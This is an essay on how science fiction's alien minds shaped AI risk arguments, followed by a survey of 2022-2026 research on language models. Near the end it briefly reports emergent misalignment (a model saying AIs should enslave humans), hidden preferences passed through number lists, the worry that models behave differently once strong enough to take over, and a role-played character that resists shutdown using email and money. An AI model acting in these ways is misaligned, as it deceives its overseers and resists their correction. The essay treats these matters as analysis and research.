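He has better evidence in a 1996 experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil. Their volunteers said firmly that God could be in many places at once, but when they retold stories in which God saved people from drowning, they had him in one place, doing one thing at a time. Another group read the same stories about Uncomp, a supercomputer whose sensors covered every square centimetre of the Earth, and made the same mistake, though less strongly. Storytelling may explain part of the effect, because a narrator has to mention one rescue before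 another. But the volunteers contradicted beliefs they had just stated, so we may still picture a machine as human even when we know it isn't.

Bostrom quoted the monster passage in 2012 to introduce his orthogonality thesis. He compared the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the television comedian Benny Hill, whose personalities seem very different, and said that we might not be able to tell their brains apart under a microscope. He thought a mind with one simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values, and he expected artificial minds to be stranger than evolved ones. This placed aliens between people and machines in strangeness, whereas Eiseley had thought nothing could be stranger than an alien.

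### Predicting a mind without empathy

Yudkowsky argues that people can predict one another because their brains are built alike. If an organ needed ten genes, and half the population had each gene independently of the others, only one person in 1,024 would have all ten. The organ would almost never work, so natural selection could not favour it. Complicated machinery must therefore be nearly universal in a species that reproduces sexually. People differ in details such as height, but they share basic emotions.

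In *Humans in Funny Suits* (2008), another blog essay, Yudkowsky calls the resulting method empathic inference. To guess how a friend will feel if we forget her birthday, we imagine how we would feel. We don't need to know anything about neurons, because we use our own brain as a working model of hers. The method fails with a mind that has emotions we lack or lacks ones we have. An alien without a sense of humour wouldn't see what was funny in a Marx Brothers film, but Yudkowsky says we shouldn't pity it, because "you've never antled", using a made-up word for whatever the alien enjoys and we can't imagine.

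"Humans in Funny Suits", the title of Yudkowsky's essay, is a phrase from science fiction fandom for aliens who think like people, whatever they look like. Even a creature of pure crystal counts if it thinks like a twentieth-century American. Film and television use such aliens partly because latex is cheap and audiences like characters they can sympathise with, but Yudkowsky thinks the deeper cause is that people do not see their own humanity as a special case.

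He is equally critical of "conveniently incomprehensible aliens", who do whatever the plot requires for mysterious reasons. He praises Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye* (1974), whose aliens must bear children regularly or die. Overpopulation has repeatedly destroyed their civilisation. Much of their behaviour follows from this, so a reader can predict what they will do without sharing their feelings.

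The charge of convenience partly fits *Solaris*. Lem gave the ocean no motive that would settle the solarists' arguments, and the ocean sends Kelvin his dead wife just when the story needs her. But most of what the ocean does, such as copying clouds or surrounding an outstretched hand, doesn't advance the plot and shows how little the solarists learn from watching. Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing with Lem about how long it could take to understand such a mind. He writes that a physical system as complex as the human brain, but unlike it, would take "scientific lifetimes" to unravel.

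Yudkowsky's example of a real alien is natural selection, which produces wings and eyes without thinking or feeling anything. Biologists used to predict it by asking what they would do in its place. Some expected animals to limit their own breeding so that the group wouldn't run out of food. But if half the pairs in a flock raise two chicks each, the other half raise four, and the chicks breed as their parents did, birds from the larger families make up two thirds of the next generation, four fifths of the one after, and eight ninths of the one after that. Restraint disappears unless something else favours it. In the 1970s the biologist Michael Wade bred flour beetles, starting new groups from the smallest existing ones. A biologist who asked what they would do in the beetles' place would probably have predicted smaller families, but the populations shrank partly because the beetles ate more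 of one another's young.

Biologists can therefore understand something by working out its rules, even if it has no mind to empathise with. In the draft chapter, Yudkowsky compares this with engineering. No method can predict what every possible computer program will do, but engineers can still build chips that multiply correctly, because they choose designs they understand. They also need to know only that a bridge will carry at least thirty tons, not exactly how much it will carry.

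Bostrom suggests three ways to predict a superintelligent machine:

- If its designers know how to give it a goal, we can expect it to pursue that goal.
- If someone makes it by copying a human brain in detail, it may inherit human motives.
- Whatever its goal, instrumental convergence suggests some of the means it will seek.

The first two depend on skills that nobody had in 2012, and the third tells us little about the machine's final goals. Natural selection is also an easy case, because its basic rule fits in a sentence and biologists have studied it for more than a century. Yudkowsky worried that researchers would accumulate working algorithms without understanding why they worked, which would make the bridge-builder's method useless to them.

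### "Three Worlds Collide"

Yudkowsky tried writing truly alien characters in "Three Worlds Collide", a story posted online in eight parts in early 2009. A human starship arrives at an exploding star and meets two alien ships. One belongs to the Babyeaters, who have far more children than they can feed and who eat most of them, although the children are conscious and beg for their lives. The custom began as a way of keeping numbers down and became the centre of their morality. In their first message, the Babyeaters reason that since the humans haven't attacked, they must eat babies too. They make the same mistake as the magazine artist, because they equate being good with eating babies and so expect any decent stranger to eat them.

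The other ship belongs to the Superhappies, who have abolished their own suffering and can't bear anyone else's. They are as appalled by humans letting their children feel pain as the humans are by the Babyeaters. They propose changing all three species. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious, humans would give up pain, and each species would adopt some of the others' values, so humans would eat babies as well.

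Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Superhappies carry out their plan. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut the route to the rest of humanity, killing billions of people who live near it.

All three species understand one another well, which separates the story from Lem's. They disagree because their final goals differ, so clearer explanations would not end the disagreement. The Superhappies want to correct our values for our own good, as we might want to correct an AI's, and most readers will feel strongly that the Superhappies should leave us alone. Bostrom's argument about goal protection suggests that an AI with goals of its own would resist too, though perhaps without any feelings about it.

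By Benford's classification, the aliens in Yudkowsky's "Three Worlds Collide" are anthropocentric. The Superhappies take human compassion to an extreme, and some human philosophers already want to abolish suffering. The Babyeaters are stranger, but they argue about ethics and send polite messages, as Card's pequeninos might. Yudkowsky made the humans strange as well, with a society that has legalised rape and finds our horror at this old-fashioned.

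### Parables for a wider audience

Yudkowsky had put the same idea more briefly in "Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps", a 2008 blog post about people who care above all that heaps of pebbles contain the right number. Heaps of 7 and 13 are right, and heaps of 8 and 9 are wrong. A heap of 91 may look right, but it is wrong because 91 is 7 times 13. The right numbers are the primes, though the Pebblesorters have never worked this out. They are confident that any machine clever enough to improve itself would build only correct heaps. The reader can see that such a machine might know exactly which heaps they approve of and still have no interest in building them.

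In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers which argues that superhuman AI built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They begin chapters with short parables. In one, gods compete by designing animals, and the god who made apes appears to be losing. Another reworks Yudkowsky's earlier story about creatures who sort pebbles into "correct" heaps, this time with birdlike aliens who believe that a nest must contain a correct number of stones.

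In these parables, a reader who feels sure that a clever machine would see that cruelty is wrong meets the same confidence in a creature that cares about stones, where it looks foolish. But the comparison assumes that morality is like a taste for prime numbers. A philosopher who believes in objective moral truths can reply that being in pain gives anyone a reason to want it to stop, whereas a heap of eight pebbles gives nobody a reason to do anything. The parables make the orthogonality thesis easy to grasp but give that philosopher no new reason to accept it.

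Reviewers focused on the book's argument about how AI gets its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraceptives. The philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers can watch how a system behaves in many situations and adjust its training, which natural selection could not do. Yudkowsky and Soares think such tests cannot settle the matter, because a system too weak to take over may behave differently once it is strong enough. Clara Collier, reviewing the book in *Asterisk* magazine, objected that it relies on a sudden leap in ability without much argument for one. A parable cannot settle either dispute, because its author decides how fast the creatures learn and whether the tests work.

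### Yudkowsky's warning about fiction

In a 2007 blog post, Yudkowsky warned against relying on stories, which he called generalisation from fictional evidence. When he mentioned AI, people often brought up *The Matrix* or the Terminator films, as if these were real cases.

One problem is that a storyteller has to choose a single outcome, while a forecaster should spread the odds over many. If a plot depends on ten independent events that each have a 70 per cent chance of happening, the whole plot is less than 3 per cent likely, yet the details make it more convincing. Another problem is anchoring, in which people's estimates tend to stay close to the first number or picture they encountered, so someone who rejects the Terminator may still imagine a slightly altered version of it.

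Yudkowsky's warning against treating fiction as evidence doesn't rule out all of his own uses of it. He uses the magazine covers and *The Matrix* as examples of how people picture other minds, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that the monsters never existed. A parable can also legitimately show that an idea is conceivable. He opens "Three Worlds Collide" by saying that its future, in which AI never worked and people still learned to travel faster than light, is impossible, so he isn't offering it as a forecast. But a story can still anchor readers' expectations even if its author disowns it. Readers who first meet the subject through hostile machines and alien ships may go on thinking of AI as an invader.

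Ted Chiang made a similar criticism of the AI risk argument itself in a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News. He discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that wants to pick more and more strawberries and covers the world with strawberry fields. Chiang thought this AI resembled a company that pursues growth at any cost, and he suggested that technology executives were imagining their own businesses. On this view, the paperclip maximizer is also modeled on human behavior.

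Chiang may well be right about why the example appeals to people in Silicon Valley, but that doesn't refute it. Instrumental convergence would lead both companies and paperclip maximizers to gather resources. Chiang also found it strange that anything so clever would have so little insight into its own behaviour. This is a direct objection to the orthogonality thesis, but it holds only if insight into a goal would give a machine a reason to drop it.

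### Tracing the influence

A resemblance between a story and a later argument proves little, and a writer's own statement proves much more. The links between science fiction and AI risk writing vary a good deal:

| Fiction | Link with AI risk writing | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Vernor Vinge's stories | Yudkowsky has said that reading Vinge as a teenager set the course of his life, and his chapter cites Vinge's 1993 essay | Strong |
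| Pulp covers, *Star Trek*, *The Matrix* | Yudkowsky discusses them by name | Strong, as mistakes to avoid |
| *The Mote in God's Eye* | Yudkowsky praises it, and the "Alderson starlines" in "Three Worlds Collide" recall its Alderson Drive | Strong for that story |
| Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965) | Klurl and Trapaucius, two machines in a dialogue Yudkowsky published in October 2025, are named after Lem's robots Trurl and Klapaucius | Strong for that dialogue |
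| Eiseley's man in feathers | Much the same joke as the monster passage, with no citation | Weak |
| Dick's "Autofac" | Much the same danger as the paperclip maximizer, with no citation | Weak |

Yudkowsky is more likely to have picked up the joke from science fiction fans, who had long made fun of the covers, than from Eiseley. In *Mind Projection Fallacy*, he mentions Phil Foglio and Nick Pollotta's comic novel *Illegal Aliens*, in which a film advertisement on a planet of insects shows a human carrying off a bug in a chiffon dress. Eiseley is still a possible source, because *The Immense Journey* sold more than a million copies, according to Library of America (2016).

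*Humans in Funny Suits* doesn't name Lem or Watts, although readers recommended *Solaris* and *Blindsight* in the comments. *Blindsight* came out too late to have shaped the draft chapter, and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* had already analysed in 2001 how an AI's psychology might differ from ours. The writers who tried hardest to imagine alien minds therefore had little visible influence on his early work, and he mainly drew on the fans' complaint that most authors hadn't tried.

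### Orthogonality without aliens

Bostrom's arguments for the orthogonality thesis don't depend on any story. One comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. A man who believes that his house is on fire runs outside because he also wants to live. If Hume was right, a machine could learn every fact, including any moral facts, and still do nothing about them unless they bore on something it already wanted.

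Many philosophers disagree with Hume and think that sincerely believing an act is wrong gives a person some motive to avoid it. Bostrom replies that a strong enough desire could outweigh that motive, as when a smoker believes he ought to stop and lights another cigarette. He also suggests that someone might build a highly intelligent system so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires. Hume's opponents would then have to show that their account of human motives applied to such a system.

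A chess program, for example, searches through possible moves and picks the one that leads to the best position. If a programmer reverses the scoring, the same search will pick the move that leads to the worst. This supports the thesis for one narrow skill, but a general intelligence might not separate cleanly into a search and a score.

In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, another blog post from 2008, Yudkowsky considers every mind that could be described in a trillion bits or fewer. There are about two to the power of a trillion of them. He argues that a claim about all of these minds has that many chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has some trait has that many chances to be true.

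The number of possible minds can't settle either kind of claim by itself. There are infinitely many prime numbers above 2, and none of them is even. If intelligence and goals were connected as tightly as being prime and being odd, the number of possible minds wouldn't matter. Yudkowsky's count is a good reason to distrust a generalisation that rests only on human examples, but showing that a brilliant mind could have a pointless goal also requires checking that nothing rules it out, which Bostrom tries to do.

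The count is also little help in predicting which minds people will build. Nearly all possible sequences of a trillion bits are gibberish, and engineers don't pick designs at random.

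## Language models compared with fictional aliens, 2022 to 2026

ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a large language model, a program that learned to write by predicting the next word in an enormous quantity of human text. Its main rivals, including Anthropic's Claude, work the same way. These systems are very different from a mind drawn at random from Yudkowsky's trillion-bit design space. They discuss grief in the words people use for it, and their training text includes more science fiction than any person has read.

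Language models are a hard case for anyone who pictures AI as an alien, because they learn from human writing but are unlike humans in most other ways. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) learned from about 300 billion words and pieces of words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day around five thousand years. For each piece, the program predicted what came next, and a training procedure adjusted its 175 billion internal numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. A child hears tens of millions of words, often while wanting or holding something.

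The numbers that make up a language model normally stay fixed once training ends. The model can follow a conversation only because software supplies the transcript so far each time it replies, and a chatbot that seems to remember last week's conversation usually has notes from it added to the transcript. A model also has no single body, and thousands of copies can hold separate conversations at once, each without access to the others.

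Yudkowsky thought that people can predict one another because their brains are built alike. A language model has no such brain but has learned from a huge amount of what human brains produce, so we easily treat it as one of us. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad points out in *A mortal, brainstorming with two superhuman LLMs* (2026) that, until now, people had only ever had open-ended conversations with other people. We therefore never evolved any protection against being fooled by a nonhuman that can hold such a conversation.

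### The shoggoth

The best-known comparison between a language model and a fictional alien is a cartoon. On 30 December 2022, a Twitter user wrote that humans couldn't accept the truth about GPT-3, so they had modified it to be understandable. @TetraspaceWest replied with two drawings of a many-eyed blob, one labelled "GPT-3" and the other labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF", with a small smiley-face mask on one of its tentacles.

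In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model and pick the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and engineers adjust the model to score well with that program. Before this training, a model will continue any text in whatever voice it suggests, such as that of a nurse's notes or a racist's rant. Afterwards, it usually writes as one polite, helpful character.

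The blob is a shoggoth, one of the rebellious slaves in Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness*. The Old Ones made shoggoths as masses of jelly that could grow whatever eyes or limbs a job needed, and controlled them by hypnotic suggestion until they developed wills of their own. Shoggoths had "no voice save the imitated accents of their bygone masters". This imitation suits a program trained on human writing better than the tentacles do.

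In a New York Times interview reprinted in O'Toole's *Meme in AI* (2024), the cartoon's creator said the shoggoth stands for something that "thinks in a way that humans don't understand", and wasn't necessarily evil or sentient. O'Toole sees a difference in motive as well as reasoning, reading the creature as indifferent to human needs and the mask as a pretence of caring. Many others have probably read it the same way, since Lovecraft's shoggoths kill their masters. According to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a version that Elon Musk posted in February 2023 got 72,000 likes before he deleted it.

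The cartoon correctly shows the friendly character as a later addition to a strange predictor. But RLHF changes the same internal numbers the model uses to predict, so the character is more than a covering. The drawing also shows a single creature with its own face behind the mask, but nothing about how a predictor works implies that such a creature exists.

### Watts's head cheeses

Readers often tell Watts that *Blindsight* predicted language models, because Rorschach talks fluently without understanding. In the interview *Peter Watts*, he says he anticipated them earlier, in his first novel, *Starfish* (1999). It has "head cheeses", slabs of cultured brain cells that people train by reward and punishment and then use to guard the internet and run machinery. Nobody can read what a head cheese has learned. One that runs the ventilation in the London Underground has learned to turn up the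 fans by watching a clock on the wall, though its trainers think it responds to arriving passengers. When vandals smash the clock, the fans stay off and people suffocate.

Real systems that learn from examples have the same problem. In 2018, John Zech and his colleagues found that a program trained to spot pneumonia on chest X-rays had partly learned to recognise which hospital each X-ray came from. The head cheese's reasoning is alien only in that it used the wrong clue, and an engineer who thought of the clock could have tested for that.

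A character in *Blindsight* says that pattern matching doesn't equal comprehension. When Knych reminded him of this, Watts replied that "maybe pattern matching does equal comprehension", reasoning that nobody knows what comprehension is and that babies also learn by matching patterns. Minutes later he said that pattern matching isn't comprehension, but asked what use comprehension is. He consistently argues that people who deny that a machine could be conscious should first explain what makes us conscious.

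Watts wrote *Conscious AI is the second scariest kind* in 2024 at the request of *The Atlantic*. He observed that few people admit AIs are intelligent, and fewer still that they might be conscious. He discussed DishBrain, a culture of about 800,000 living brain cells that researchers taught to play the video game *Pong* by answering each hit with a regular signal and each miss with noise. The training relied on a theory that brains work to make their surroundings predictable. In a blog post, *Underdog Overdrive*, Watts warned that the field was moving so fast that the essay was probably already out of date.

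### Chiang's fictional characters

In June 2026 the same magazine published Ted Chiang's *No, Artificial Intelligence Is Not Conscious*. Chiang, whose "Story of Your Life" imagined aliens with a consciousness quite unlike ours, thinks a chatbot has none. A model can write a conversation between Julius Caesar and Genghis Khan, he argues, and nobody thinks either man has come back to life. It can also write a conversation between a user and a helpful chatbot, and the chatbot doesn't become real when a real person types the user's lines. Chiang regards the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude, an 84-page document describing its intended values, as a character sheet for a role-playing game.

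A passage of his that Language Log's *Annals of Anthropomorphism* reprints answers, in effect, Watts's demand for an explanation. He argues that we don't need a full theory of consciousness to know that a Word document containing a conversation doesn't wake up whenever somebody opens it. He is right that we can rule some things out without a theory. But the document does nothing by itself, so the example doesn't rule out experience in a chatbot, which, if there is any, would presumably occur while the model computes the next word.

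Chiang's other argument is stronger. He wouldn't believe even a sharp video of an astronaut at Alpha Centauri unless he already had good evidence of landings on Mars and trips to the outer planets, because faking a video is much easier than building the ship. Likewise, a program trained on human conversation would produce moving remarks about its feelings whether or not it had any, so those remarks are poor evidence of consciousness, though they aren't evidence against it.

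Before taking the possibility seriously, Chiang would want to see a program with a physical or virtual body that could survive as well as a lizard, then others that matched mice in responding to novelty, wolves in social life and chimpanzees in toolmaking. He would expect people to teach one to communicate only after that. Evolution followed this order, but Chiang concedes that it may not be the only one. Engineers, for example, achieved long-distance flight without first building a machine that could perch on a branch.

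Ted Chiang thinks consciousness needs a body because it needs emotions, and he thinks an emotion like desperation can't be separated from stress hormones. The journalist Ingram (2026) objects in *Is Atlantic writer Ted Chiang conscious?* that some patients who can't move at all have rich inner lives. Those patients still have hormones, so this doesn't refute Chiang. A better objection is that a virtual body has no hormones. If simulated hormones would be good enough, Chiang has to explain why a simulation of some other part of a mind would not be.

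### Seth on living brains

The neuroscientist Anil Seth explains more fully why the material might matter in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, a prize-winning essay for Noema. He starts with our biases, arguing that we wonder whether language models are conscious only because they use language. Nobody he knows of has claimed that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is conscious, although it resembles a language model inside.

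Seth then disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, whatever material it runs on. Engineers designed computers so that one program could run on many machines, but brains evolved without any need to separate software from hardware. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so he thinks a silicon part could replace them perfectly only if it also had a metabolism. Timing also matters to a living thing, which has to keep working continuously or fall apart, while a computation is the same whether its steps are a microsecond or a million years apart.

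Seth's waste example proves less than he suggests, because a silicon neuron could copy the timing of the firing without producing any waste, just as an electric clock keeps time without a pendulum. Whether the copy would lack something essential is the question in dispute. Seth is right, though, that nobody has shown computation to be enough for consciousness. In his journal paper *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he concludes that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

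Crediting language models with understanding because of their computations also has awkward consequences. Language Log describes a June 2026 paper by Adrian de Wynter, who built and trained a small neural network inside the strategy game *Age of Empires II*. In principle, a large enough game could do any computation a neural network does, so anyone who holds this view seems committed to saying that such a game understands too. Readers who already accept that a sheet of carbohydrate can compute minds, as it does for Egan's squid, may accept this as well.

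### Schwitzgebel's fog

In his short book *AI and Consciousness* (2026), the American philosopher Schwitzgebel argues that nobody knows whether AI systems are conscious or soon will be, and that nobody will know before companies have built millions of systems whose consciousness is disputable. On this view, Chiang's "Absolutely not" is a mistake, and so is confidence that AI is conscious. Schwitzgebel notes that eminent experts disagree. In 2023 the philosopher David Chalmers put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at about 25 per cent. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton says it already exists, while Seth and others think it a distant prospect at best. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25 per cent expected conscious AI within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100.

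Expert disagreement is good evidence that a question isn't obvious, but weak evidence about the answer. Schwitzgebel's deeper reason for doubt is that we can't tell which features of our own consciousness every conscious being must have. One candidate is unity, the way a person's sights, sounds and thoughts at any moment belong to one experience. A system without unity can't be conscious if unity is essential, but it might be if unity is only a feature of human consciousness. People will have to decide how to treat these systems anyway, and one of the options he lists is "incomprehensibly alien". Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Are you saying machines will become conscious?* that they left consciousness out of their book because their argument concerns only intelligence.

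### Where the models resemble people

Experiments can reveal more about motive and reasoning than about consciousness. Most of the experiments below used models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have since replaced.

In 2025, Changde Du and his colleagues tested whether models group things as people do. They gave two models sets of three objects from a list of 1,854 and asked which was the odd one out. They used the 4.7 million answers to work out 66 dimensions that explained the choices. People could easily interpret many of the dimensions, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements. This is evidence against a large difference between how models and people reason, at least about everyday things that people have described in writing.

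Some writers infer that language models work like brains. *The case for Claude and ChatGPT having subjective experiences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a program which predicts human text well enough must eventually recover the process that produced it. It cites a 2022 study that recorded brain activity in epilepsy patients and found that the brain, like the models, predicts upcoming words. But good prediction doesn't require the same mechanism. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the positions of the planets quite well with a system of circles that the planets don't follow.

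Models also pick up human biases, sometimes in exaggerated form. Vanessa Cheung and her colleagues (2025) gave several models and 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. People tend to think that causing harm by acting is worse than allowing it by doing nothing, and the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second study, with 474 people, most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so they might reject both an action and its opposite. The people showed no such tendency. Comparing versions of the models suggested that both biases came from the training that turns a predictor into a chatbot, rather than from the predictor itself.

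### Where they don't

Language models can also reach ordinary answers by unfamiliar methods. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the total at about 92, while another determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the standard school method of carrying the one. The difference in reasoning is real but small, and the researchers could understand it once they had looked. People also often give wrong accounts of how they reached a decision, as the model did here.

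Alex Cloud and his colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers that never mentioned animals, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before the training and more than 60 per cent afterwards. It is hard to picture a person acquiring a preference this way. The effect generally vanished when the two models had different starting points, so the lists seem to carry a signal that only a nearly identical model picks up. No reader could find owls in the numbers, so the result is relevant to incomprehensibility as well as reasoning. The signal is incomprehensible only in a practical sense, though, because the researchers could measure its effect and partly explain it.

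The finding most relevant to motive came the same year, when Jan Betley and his colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without telling them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the model then gave malicious answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time. The original model never gave malicious answers to these questions. The effect disappeared when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

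Training the model to write careless code also led it to praise dictators, which wouldn't happen with a human programmer. Its answers were familiar, though, and in some of them it expressed admiration for murderous computers from science fiction. If these answers show what lies behind the mask, it looks more like a stock villain from human fiction than a shoggoth.

### Self-monitoring and a workspace

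In *Blindsight*, James asks a captive scrambler to name what it sees, and it leaves itself out. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic ran a better test of self-monitoring in 2025. He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, added it to a language model's processing during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions, and reported no injected thought in 100 trials without one. The model therefore has some access to its own states. Scramblers supposedly lack this kind of self-monitoring, though a system could have it without feeling anything.

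Global workspace theory, perhaps the leading scientific theory of consciousness, holds that many brain processes compete, and that we are conscious of whatever wins and becomes available to the others. In June 2026 Ingram quoted the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who thought AI systems were reasonably likely to have something like a workspace soon. In July, Gurnee and colleagues reported workspace-like structure in language models.

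If the theory is right and the resemblance is close, this finding is a serious reason to think that some models might be conscious. Seth would not be persuaded, because the structure isn't part of a living body. Watts's complaint about functionalist theories would also apply, since a newsroom with a noticeboard makes selected information available to everyone in it, and few people think the newsroom is conscious. Defenders of the theory would have to say what more a workspace needs.

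### Shanahan's role play

In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan, a British computer scientist whom Chiang cites, and two co-authors suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a role, which avoids treating it as a person or as a simple tool. We can then say that the character believes or wants something, as we say that Hamlet suspects his uncle, without claiming that the program does. Their view differs from the cartoon because they don't assume that there is an actor underneath with opinions of its own.

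The paper illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A human player thinks of an object and sticks to it. A chatbot that gives only yes or no answers may not have chosen one, so if the user regenerates its final answer, it can name a different object that fits all its earlier replies. Newer models that write private notes before replying could commit to an object in those notes, but the example still shows how misleading it can be to assume that a human-sounding answer came about the way a person's would.

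The proposal is useful in practice because it distinguishes between causes of false statements that calling a chatbot a liar or a broken calculator would hide. The chatbot may be making things up, repeating an error from its training data, or playing a deceitful character. Asking the same question many times helps to separate the first case from the other two, because invented answers tend to vary and the others tend to stay the same.

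Later OpenAI research fits the idea fairly well. In 2025 its researchers examined models that had become malicious in the way Betley described, and found an internal feature associated with a toxic character. Strengthening the feature made a model more malicious, weakening it made the model less so, and training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

Shanahan doesn't share Chiang's certainty about consciousness. In a 2016 essay for Aeon, he asked whether we could recognise a conscious being very unlike us. He argued that it makes little sense to call something conscious if nobody could ever find out, much as Davidson argued about untranslatable speech. He suggested that we would have to live and interact with such a being before deciding. This is difficult with a chatbot, because a character can vanish when the conversation ends. Role play can also cause real harm. A program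 that plays a character who wants to avoid being switched off, and that can send emails and move money, may do exactly what a machine with that goal would do.
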